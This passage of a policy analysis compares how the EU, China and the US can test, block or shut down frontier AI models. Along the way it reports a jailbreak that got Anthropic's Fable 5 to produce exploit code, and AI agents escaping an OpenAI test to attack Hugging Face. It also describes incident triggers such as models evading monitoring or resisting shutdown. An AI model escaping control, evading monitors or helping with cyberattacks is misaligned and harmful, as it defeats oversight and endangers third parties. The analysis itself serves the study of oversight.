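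Four months is a short time for a regulator to build a case that will survive in court, and the AI Office is small. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, and Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* counts 40 people working on AI safety. More than 30 providers received letters, so the Office has little more than one safety official for each. Frontier companies can assign far more people to answering its questions.

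Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that taking a model off the market is also a weak remedy because the provider can say it has shut that model down and is using a different one. He suggested regulators might instead require specific precautions, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the company fixes the problem. Cutting off access would address the cause of the summer's accidents more directly than a recall, if the Commission can require it for a model in testing.

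### China's test before launch

China's rules let officials reject an AI service before the public can use it. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must complete a security assessment and register. In practice, this requirement covers almost any public chatbot.

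The provider tests its own service or hires someone to do it. It then files the results with the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, along with its test questions, its list of blocked keywords and information about its training data. Provincial officials usually try out the service before they pass the file to the national office. The procedure is called "filing" in Chinese, but it works much like a licence because the provider can't lawfully launch until the CAC accepts the file. An app that uses someone else's registered model goes through a simpler local procedure.

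A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has set the pass marks since November 2025. It is formally a recommendation, but providers use it to prepare their assessments.

| What the provider tests | Smallest sample checked by people | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Answers to general test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
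| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

Because of the last row, a provider can't pass by making its model refuse every sensitive question. The questions in that row cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, which a cautious provider might prefer the model not to discuss. The standard also prohibits providers from using a source of training data if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or harmful. This rule directly affects development, but officials check compliance only when the provider applies to launch.

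The CAC had registered 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 600 by November 2025. Officials can order an unregistered service to correct the problem or suspend it, and can have foreign services blocked. Apple removed more than 100 AI apps from its Chinese store shortly before the measures took effect. The CAC said it had dealt with more than 3,500 apps and other products in the first stage of a 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI. That total includes unregistered services as well as products with other violations.

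### What the Chinese test leaves out

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first covers content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state, along with terrorism, violence and pornography. The others cover discrimination, commercial violations such as stealing trade secrets, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The list omits loss of control and the ability to help someone develop a biological weapon.

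Some of the tests might catch part of the weapons problem, because a question about making a bomb could count as terrorist or violent content. But they check whether the model refuses, not how much it could help someone who got around the refusal. The pass mark may also be tolerable for insults, but it is too lenient for content that could cause catastrophic harm, such as instructions for making a pandemic virus. If a model answers 5% of the questions it should refuse, and each attempt is independent, a person who asks in 20 different ways has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95²⁰).

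Chinese officials know about these dangers. A technical document from February 2024, which preceded the standard, advised providers to be cautious about AI that can deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. It also mentioned biological and chemical weapons, but it set no pass mark for any of these risks. A national AI safety framework published in September 2025 discusses loss of control and weapons at greater length, but it is guidance, and companies don't have to pass a test based on it.

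The Interim Measures also exempt companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A developer can therefore train a frontier model, or let agents run inside the company, without registering. Publishing weights for download is not obviously a "service", so the system may do little about one of the main ways Chinese models spread. The Chinese government can pressure companies in other ways and could probably stop a training run that alarmed it, but only if officials learned of the danger and chose to act.

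### How the two regimes meet the four conditions

| Condition | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| A precise rule | The compute threshold is precise, but each company decides what risk is acceptable | The pass marks are precise, but they mostly concern content |
| Detection before harm | Companies must report, and the Commission can evaluate models, but its access before release is disputed | Officials can test public services before launch, but not for loss of control |
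| Power to stop the work | The Commission can keep a model off the EU market, but has no express power to stop training | The CAC can prevent a launch or suspend a service, but training needs no registration |
| Reach over the unwilling | Applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU, but not to those that stay out | Applies to public services in China and allows blocking of foreign ones, but not to purely internal use |

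China's rules are better at stopping a product, because the provider has to wait for the regulator's decision, while Europe's better address the dangers most relevant to catastrophe. An obvious improvement would be to combine the two by making developers pass a test for weapons capability and loss of control before release. The pass mark would be hard to set. Officials can read 1,000 of a model's answers and count the unacceptable ones, but no comparable count shows that a model won't escape human control.

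Neither regime can do much about a developer that avoids its market. Losing European or Chinese customers would be a serious penalty for most large companies, though American developers already do without much of the Chinese market. That threat does not deter a criminal with stolen weights, and it may do little to deter a company that expects its next model to be worth more than all its current sales.

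### The objection that rules slow useful work

Companies complain that these rules delay useful products and put European firms at a disadvantage. In 2025 European technology firms and some large American ones pressed the EU to slow down, according to Dawn, but the Commission refused to delay the rules for general-purpose models. The EU has since partly accepted the complaint about the Act as a whole. The Digital Omnibus states that delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities had made the burden of compliance "heavier than expected".

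The usual reply is that makers of aircraft and medicines follow much stricter rules and still make money. The comparison especially favours the European rules on general-purpose models, because these impose no waiting period. They also reserve the most expensive duties for models above the compute threshold, whose developers can usually afford a few more evaluations.

The comparison is weaker for a system of prior approval like the one Russell wants, because AI products don't last as long. A standard review of a new medicine in the United States takes about ten months. If the medicine then has ten years of protected sales, the review equals about 8% of that period. A frontier model may be out of date within a year, so a three-month review could take a quarter of its useful life. For a model expected to earn $1 billion a year, that would mean $250 million in lost sales, and patients or researchers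 who would benefit from it would also have to wait.

China's experience is some evidence that requiring a check before launch doesn't have to severely damage an industry. Registration often takes months, and Chinese developers have still produced some of the world's best open-weight models. But passing China's content tests is much easier than proving that a model can't escape human control, and developers can publish weights while they wait for registration.

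The commercial cost of waiting is also smaller if every competitor has to wait equally long, but European rules alone can't guarantee that. A company can release a model elsewhere first and bring it to Europe later, and what someone does with it abroad can still harm people in the EU.

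## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government made a company take a frontier model off the market within hours, which neither the European Commission nor any American state has done. The Commerce Department used export control law, which is meant to limit foreign access to sensitive goods and knowledge. It ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from two models, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. The department lifted the order 18 days later.

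### From release to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was for the general public and had more safeguards than Mythos 5, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work.

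The US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. A person close to the company said officials had approved the release, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then found a way around some of the safeguards (a "jailbreak"). They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The government learned of their report, and senior officials held tense calls with Dario Amodei. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a White House official who called the order "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

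At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own employees. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in that time, so it disabled both models worldwide by midnight. Its older models stayed available.

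### Reactions and a gradual return

On Sunday about 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the order. They wrote that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the government had taken the best tools away from the people who defend computer systems.

Politicians in Europe were more worried about depending on Washington. Bracy quotes Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, as saying that a nation that relies on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". Al Carns, a British MP and former minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British hospitals were piloting.

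Anthropic's engineers met Commerce officials in Washington on 15 June. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick a letter with 12 questions (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). The four asked what evidence he had relied on, whether other models had the same capability and what would persuade him to withdraw the order. On 23 June a customer, Legion LegalTech, asked a federal court to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026).

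On 26 June, Lutnick allowed certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available to the public again the next day.

### How export law reached a chatbot

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department regulate exports of goods, software and technical knowledge, mainly those with both civilian and military uses. The department's rules under the act cover nearly everything in the United States and American products anywhere in the world. But an exporter needs a licence only if a further rule requires one, according to *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* by the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the department's export controls.

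Such a requirement usually comes from published lists of items and destinations. The department can also impose one on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately, without public consultation, and normally stays private. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that officials have used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. The letter to Anthropic was broader, covering all foreign nationals worldwide.

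Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. One is a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used it. The other is a rule against exports that might end up with military intelligence services in China, Russia and a few other countries. Neither ground had previously supported a ban on foreigners from every country, including allies.

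The ban applied inside the United States because of the "deemed export" rule. Under this rule, sharing controlled technology or source code with a foreign national in the country counts as exporting it to that person's home country, since the person could take the knowledge there. For example, an engineer in San Francisco who shows controlled source code to a French colleague on a work visa has exported it to France. The rule does not apply if the colleague is a US citizen or permanent resident.

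It is much less clear that letting someone use a chatbot is an export. A person who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer but never sees the model's weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a "release" of technology has to reveal the technology itself, and calls the government's reading "a considerable stretch". The bureau itself said in opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. In January, the House had passed a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that most members thought the department lacked that power.

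The government's best reply may be that a rival developer can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which involves asking it an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers. But according to Harvard Law Review, the deemed export rule doesn't cover finished programs, even though skilled engineers can reconstruct source code from them.

Another theory is that the models' dangerous answers are the export. The rules define "technology" to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item, so instructions for a cyberweapon might qualify. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that, under this theory, a complete ban on foreign access would depend on showing that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, which was the point in dispute.

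### Who could have overruled the order

No court decided whether the order was lawful. Legion dropped its case after the models returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion.

The case would have been difficult anyway, because 50 U.S.C. § 4821 exempts export controls from most of the law that makes federal agencies consult the public and lets courts overturn arbitrary decisions. A company can still argue that the department exceeded its powers, as Legion did, or that it violated the Constitution. The company can also ask the head of the bureau to reconsider, but in this case that meant asking an official to overrule his own boss.

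The government did little internal checking either. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not formally reviewed the order and didn't need to, as S&P Global (2026) reported. The State, Defense and Energy departments do review licence applications, so considering whether to let one foreigner use the models again involves more departments than banning all foreigners did.

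### Whether the danger justified the order

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, gave the fullest public defence of the order. He said that a partner trusted by both sides had shown that the safeguards could fail, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He also said the technique made a cyberweapon usable. Kessler later said that the department had relied on the government's own assessment of the risks, not on a phone call from Amazon.

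Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* presents a case for acting first and checking later. If officials wait for a full technical review and the danger turns out to be real, foreign attackers may already have what they need, whereas officials who act immediately can restore access if they turn out to be wrong. This is a reasonable argument for a short emergency pause, but it would justify a pause over almost any alarming report, and 18 days is a long time for a customer whose business depends on the model.

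Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the letter gave no specific reasons and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of one narrow technique. The company's later tests found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also write the same demonstration code. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers". It suspects that no developer can currently make a model that resists every jailbreak, so a rule that any jailbreak is grounds for withdrawal would require every model to be withdrawn.

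Russell would presumably answer that argument with "so be it", as he told the Senate about products that can't meet a safety standard. But he wants a published standard that applies to every developer. The government withdrew one company's models over something its competitors' models could also do, and it reportedly had no plans to restrict the others.

Politics may have played a part. Earlier in the year, the administration had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the June order. The danger may still have been real, but without a published standard, nobody outside the government could tell whether the order was meant to address it or to punish the company.

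The public evidence suggests Anthropic was right that this jailbreak added little to what attackers could already do. Anthropic made the comparisons itself, but it says researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre also found its safeguards extraordinarily strong. The government still had some reason to worry, because only safeguards separate Fable 5 from the much more dangerous Mythos 5, and Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a jailbreak that defeats them broadly.

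### The terms of the return

Lutnick's letter of 30 June lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. The department kept the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. Spencer Fane notes that the letter doesn't specify what would justify restoring them, and doesn't promise Anthropic notice, a hearing or an appeal.

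Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it blocks more harmless requests from programmers than before. The company promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards so they could run their own tests before release.

Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to GovCon Wire. Such an approval is close to a licensing decision, although the executive order of 2 June that set up the voluntary testing framework had expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they ignored that framework. At the government's request, OpenAI had already limited the first release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to approved customers.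 The framework remained formally voluntary, but developers had seen what could happen to a company that clashed with the government over a release.

CyberScoop reported that Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under President George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the controls but warned about "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". An unpredictable threat can make companies cautious, but it leaves them with little idea of what to avoid. A developer could learn from the two letters that it should stay on good terms with the Commerce Department, but it would learn almost nothing about how safe a model has to be.

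### Who the order could not reach

The R Street Institute, a think tank that criticised the order, argues that export controls work only where physical chokepoints exist. One existed here because both models ran on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. The export rules exclude published software, so if Anthropic had published the weights, the department would have had trouble even claiming authority over the copies.

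Anthropic shut the models down worldwide partly because it did not know its users' nationalities. The order allowed Americans to keep using both models, even if they wanted to attack a power grid, but barred foreigners, including British researchers who were studying the models. A company that already knew its users' nationalities could have cut off only the foreigners. The order gives companies a strong reason to collect that information. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises businesses to find out which of their foreign staff can access such models. A second order like this one might therefore remove much less from the market.

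### Whether the same law could stop a training run

Suppose officials fear that a model being trained in Texas could escape human control. Someone would first have to tell them about the training run, since export law doesn't require developers to report one. They could then send the company an "is informed" letter covering the model's weights. The letter would have a stronger legal basis than the June order, because Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest example of technology that export law can control.

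The letter could stop the company from copying the weights to a data centre abroad or sharing them with foreign staff. If 300 people were working on the run and 100 were foreign nationals without permanent residence, those 100 would have to stop handling the weights that evening. The other 200 could lawfully continue on the same chips, though the company might pause for a few days to reorganise. Export law restricts who receives a technology, and training a model at home with American staff doesn't transfer it to anyone.

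Such an order could make the run more dangerous. Rozenshtein warns that a control on weights might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. The order also wouldn't cover American employees who used the finished model inside the company. When OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face a month later, they were running inside OpenAI, so a ban on foreign customers would not have prevented the attack.

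Officials could pressure the company indirectly by warning that they would never license the model for foreign users. Like the threat of losing the European market, that warning would matter much less to a developer that wanted the model mainly for its own research, and hardly at all to a foreign developer that didn't depend on American technology.

Both Rozenshtein and Anthropic think the United States needs a proper law for such decisions. Rozenshtein says that if Washington wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress must set meaningful standards and a defined process. Only days before Lutnick's letter arrived, Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous releases. He had also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, but the export rules did not provide it.

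## Bills in the US Congress to license, block or shut down models

Members of Congress have proposed several bills that would give the federal government clear authority over dangerous models, but none had passed by early December 2026. One would require companies to get a permit before training an advanced model. Others would let officials block a release or order a shutdown. An accident at OpenAI in July became the sponsors' main example, although few of the bills would clearly have prevented it.

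### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an AI agent had broken into its systems, but it did not yet know whose agent it was, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Five days later OpenAI admitted responsibility. Its models had escaped from an internal test of their hacking ability, for which OpenAI had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards. Reuters later reported that the agent had also compromised a client of the technology firm Modal.

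PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* reports that the attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released. A law on releases could not have applied to the unreleased model. Approving GPT-5.6 Sol for public use would not have made the test safe, because OpenAI ran the test with safeguards off. To prevent the attack, a law would have had to govern how OpenAI tested its models or whether it could train them.

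### Four proposals compared

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* proposes the earliest intervention. Its sponsors are Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that the Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz have been negotiating with the Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar over a power to block model releases.

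Two bipartisan House bills would let officials intervene in an emergency. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, sponsored the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act in November, but the terms given here are from the July version.

| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar draft | FRONTIER Act (July text) | AI Kill Switch Act |
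|---|---|---|---|---|
| When officials could act | Before training | Before release | During development, internal use or release | After an incident |
| Who is covered | Anyone developing "advanced" AI, as a new department defines it | Developers of the most capable models | For emergency orders, anyone who has started training a model with over 10²⁶ operations | Companies that sell access to a system costing over $100 million in computing and earn at least $500 million a year from it |
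| Trigger | Training without a permit, or building superintelligence | A model judged unsafe | An imminent catastrophic risk | An incident such as loss of control or resistance to shutdown |
| Standard of proof | For permits, rules the new department would write | Under negotiation | A preliminary determination, then a written finding | A determination that an incident has occurred |
| Sanction | Up to 20 years in prison, 10-year bans from the industry, a "corporate death penalty" | A blocked release | Up to $10 million per violation per day, and up to 10 years in prison | Up to $20 million a day for defying an order |
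| Appeal | None given in the sponsors' summary | Federal court | A hearing at the Commerce Department, then federal court | The Department of Homeland Security, and a federal appeals court |
| Status | Introduced in the House (H.R. 10538) | No published text by mid-September | Introduced in the House (H.R. 9925) | Introduced in the House (H.R. 9917) |

### A permit before training

The Sanders and Casar bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency wrote safety rules. After that, companies would need the agency's permission to work on advanced AI (Wilkins, 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*). They would also have to give the agency complete access to their data centres and computer systems. The agency could change the definition of "advanced" as the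 technology improved.

This proposal is the closest of the four to the licensing of nuclear power stations. An inspector inside OpenAI could have examined the July test before it began, and the agency could have required a secure test environment as a condition of the permit. Prison terms would also make the law harder to ignore, because executives would have to serve them personally, whereas a company can treat a fine as an expense of getting ahead of its competitors.

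*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, presents the bill as a way to hold companies to their word. It quotes past promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if they could not make a model safe. It also lists recent accidents at all three companies and criticizes OpenAI for taking nearly two weeks to discover one of them.

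The bill's weak point is its definition of superintelligence, which would cover a system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Most people use the word for something far beyond human ability. A prosecutor could argue that models already on sale meet the bill's definition, while a defendant could name many tasks at which they still fail. US courts can strike down a criminal law that doesn't make clear what it forbids, so a vague definition is especially risky in a law that carries 20-year sentences.

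The definition also covers a system that can plan how to disempower humanity and carry out the plan. This describes the danger well, but nobody can safely run the test that would settle whether a system has that ability.

Another practical problem is that the pause's length would depend on the president who appointed the agency's head, because the pause would end when the agency was running and had issued its rules. A president who disliked the law could appoint someone who quickly approved weak rules. A president who was merely slow could stop American development for years.

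### Access or a veto before release

Several Senate proposals would apply later, when a company wants to release a finished model. One would have created an AI Safety Board with 45 days' access to a model before release. Opponents blocked it in late September, around the time President Trump and company leaders signed their voluntary accord.

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a different bill in July. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), developers would have to register frontier models and give the National Security Agency (NSA) their weights at least 21 days before release. A company that refused would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available. The minimum fine would be less than 4% of the sales of a model earning $1 billion a year.

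Warner's bill defines a frontier model by what it can do, not by how much computing went into it. The term covers models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health, and models that someone could modify to do so (U.S. Senate, 2026). Unlike a compute threshold, this definition won't become outdated, but a developer may not know that a model is covered until it tests the finished version.

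Officials with access to a model can find a danger but may lack the power to stop its release. A 2025 U.S. Senate bill would prohibit developers from deploying an advanced AI system unless they complied with an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

The draft by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar would let the government block a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. It would also impose a duty of care, requiring companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A duty of care, like "unreasonable risk" in California's vetoed bill, is hard to apply where no settled practice exists.

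Thune leads the Senate's Republican majority and Cruz chairs the committee responsible for the subject, so their draft had better prospects than most. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that sources considered it the only bill with a chance before 2027. When the terms leaked in September, the negotiators still disagreed about how much power the government should have.

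None of these release rules would have stopped the July attack. The duty of care might have applied to the test, since it covers how companies design their models, but a court would probably have considered it only after the damage was done.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development or internal use as well as its release. No law in California, New York or the EU expressly allows officials to do this.

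The Secretary would first have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with a weapon, commit a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evade human control.

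If the Commerce Department learns that a half-trained model has been trying to escape from its developer's computers, the Secretary normally has to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, but can skip both if the danger is too immediate. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the company receives it. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the government must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.

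The provisional order expires after at most 45 days, in this case on 15 April. To continue the suspension, the Secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed on fresh findings. Until the final order is issued, the company can go to court only on constitutional grounds. The court can overturn the final order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but the order normally stays in force while the case continues.

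This procedure is much fairer than the one Anthropic faced in June. The Secretary must give reasons, state what would end the order and inform Congress within three days. But the company could still wait up to 45 days for an ordinary court challenge, two and a half times as long as the June order lasted.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out another improvised export order on those grounds, but it would leave the government without a fallback if the Secretary refused to act.

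The bill relies mainly on independent verification organisations, private bodies that the Commerce Department would license, to find the danger in time. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire one. The verifier would have continuing access to the company's records and report at least every six months. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

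OpenAI would presumably have had such a verifier in July, and a good one might have questioned the test environment. After the attack, the Secretary could have suspended further tests, but only if the Secretary found that another accident might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cost over $1 billion. OpenAI could have replied that the attack caused no harm on that scale. The company would probably have had to report the attack anyway, because the FRONTIER Act, unlike California's law, counts loss of control as a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt.

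For routine assessments, the verifier would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test could permit enormous risks. US agencies value the prevention of one death at about $13 million when they assess safety rules. At that rate, preventing the deaths of all eight billion people would be worth about $104 quadrillion, and eliminating a 10% chance of those deaths would be worth about $10 quadrillion. Russell puts the value of AGI at $14 quadrillion, so a developer could argue that a system with a 10% chance of killing everyone passed the test. A sensible verifier would reject this argument, but Congress could rule it out by setting a maximum acceptable risk.

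### A shutdown order after an incident

The AI Kill Switch Act would require large companies to keep the technical ability to cut off users and shut down their models. In a "covered incident", the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, from restricting some users to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights so that investigators could study what happened.

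A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also take the case to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

The trigger is much easier to meet than the FRONTIER Act's. An incident counts even if nobody is hurt, as long as a model hides its actions from monitoring software, interferes with a shutdown or pursues a goal that its developer and operator did not intend. Read literally, the bill might cover an AI customer-service agent that changed a company's refund rules without permission. The bill requires a proportionate response, which should prevent a national shutdown in such a case but would leave officials with a lot of discretion.

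Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) claims that the bill addresses both the Hugging Face attack and the problem that led to the June export order, but the bill fits neither very well. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the Hugging Face attack happened while OpenAI was testing its models. The government could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. The June case concerned a person getting around a model's safeguards, and a model that does what such a person asks has not obviously escaped anyone's control.

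The timing may explain the poor fit. The bill's text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

A shutdown capability also helps only if someone notices the problem in time. In July, OpenAI found out only after the attack was over. The capability also wouldn't work on copies of published weights. The basic requirement is still worth having, because a company that can't switch off its own model can't contain it. Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported the requirement.

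Fines under either House bill might not be enough to make a large company obey. OpenAI takes in $20 billion a year, or about $55 million a day, while the maximum daily fine is $10 million for one violation of a FRONTIER Act order and $20 million under the Kill Switch Act. The FRONTIER Act's threat of prison is probably more persuasive. Under the Kill Switch Act, the Attorney General could also go to court to enforce an order.

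### Who should run the tests

Klobuchar insists that developers must work with government experts to test and verify their models. These experts can use classified information that private testers lack. For example, a tester has to know how nuclear weapons work to judge whether a model's advice would help someone build one. Government experts also don't depend on the developer for their income.

Government agencies have trouble hiring enough experts and keeping up with new models. The EU's AI Office, for example, is small for the number of companies it oversees. Giving officials a model's weights, as Warner proposes, also creates another copy for spies to steal. And the NSA, which breaks into foreign computer systems, might be tempted to use a model's dangerous hacking ability instead of having it removed.

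The FRONTIER Act's private verifiers could hire more freely, but each would depend for business on the company it assessed. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own products. The bill tries to limit the problem by setting conflict-of-interest rules and letting the government revoke a verifier's licence.

However, the bill protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes. A victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Verifiers might find it impossible to get insurance without this protection, but it leaves a careless verifier with little to fear except losing its licence, which may happen only after a disaster. Government testing seems better for weapons and for any decision to stop a model, while private verifiers could do much of the routine checking.

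### Whether state laws would survive

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Obernolte and Trahan's first draft, in June, would have overridden state AI laws for three years. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, told the Washington Examiner in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

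The sponsors then narrowed the clause. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, called the result "the strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement published by Capitol Releases. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new bill.

The July clause has no end date, though. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo audits or report incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. The clause also mentions requirements to get approval before developing or releasing a model, so it would probably prevent states from licensing AI developers.

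States would keep their general laws, including those on consumer protection. California's suit against OpenAI relies on such laws, so it could probably continue. State attorneys general could ask to receive reports and help enforce some of the federal duties. The maximum fine for breaching those duties is $1 million per violation, as in California, but each day would count separately, so a 30-day violation could cost $30 million.

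Rep. Jay Obernolte's office argues for a national standard because it would prevent "a patchwork of state regulations". For the duties in the July bill, the exchange looks reasonable, because states would mainly give up reporting rules and the federal government would gain the power to stop a model. But if federal officials never used that power, the states could not step in with their own rules. Congress could reduce this risk by letting states adopt stricter rules, or by making the override of state law expire unless the federal system was working.

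*Congress moves at tech pace* also points out that the July bill dropped the June draft's protections for employees who reported dangers. Employees are often the only people outside management who know what a company does with an unreleased model, so removing their protection makes violations harder to detect.

### Whether licensing protects large companies

Critics of licensing fear that it would help the biggest developers. If compliance took 100 employees at $500,000 each per year, the total cost of $50 million would be 0.25% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but 25% for one that takes in $200 million. Large companies can also lend experts to the regulator and shape its rules around their own methods. When Sam Altman suggested a licensing agency to the Senate in 2023, some critics suspected that he wanted to keep competitors out.

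Licensing could keep out competitors, but the high cost of frontier training already excludes most of them. A start-up that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on one model can probably afford a safety team. Licensing above a high threshold would also not cover university researchers and ordinary software companies. They would be affected mainly if the agency lowered the threshold, which is a good reason for the law to limit that power.

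Licensing also helps careful developers, who fall behind if they pause alone. A permit requirement makes their US competitors wait for the same approval, though this doesn't help if foreign developers take the lead.

The FRONTIER Act tries to avoid burdening small companies by giving larger ones more duties. A developer has to publish and follow a safety framework only if it has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. A rich start-up with no revenue would escape that duty, as it escapes most duties in California. But the emergency orders apply to anyone who has begun training a frontier model, whatever their revenue. The bill is right to drop the exemption for these orders, because a model's danger doesn't depend on its developer's revenue.

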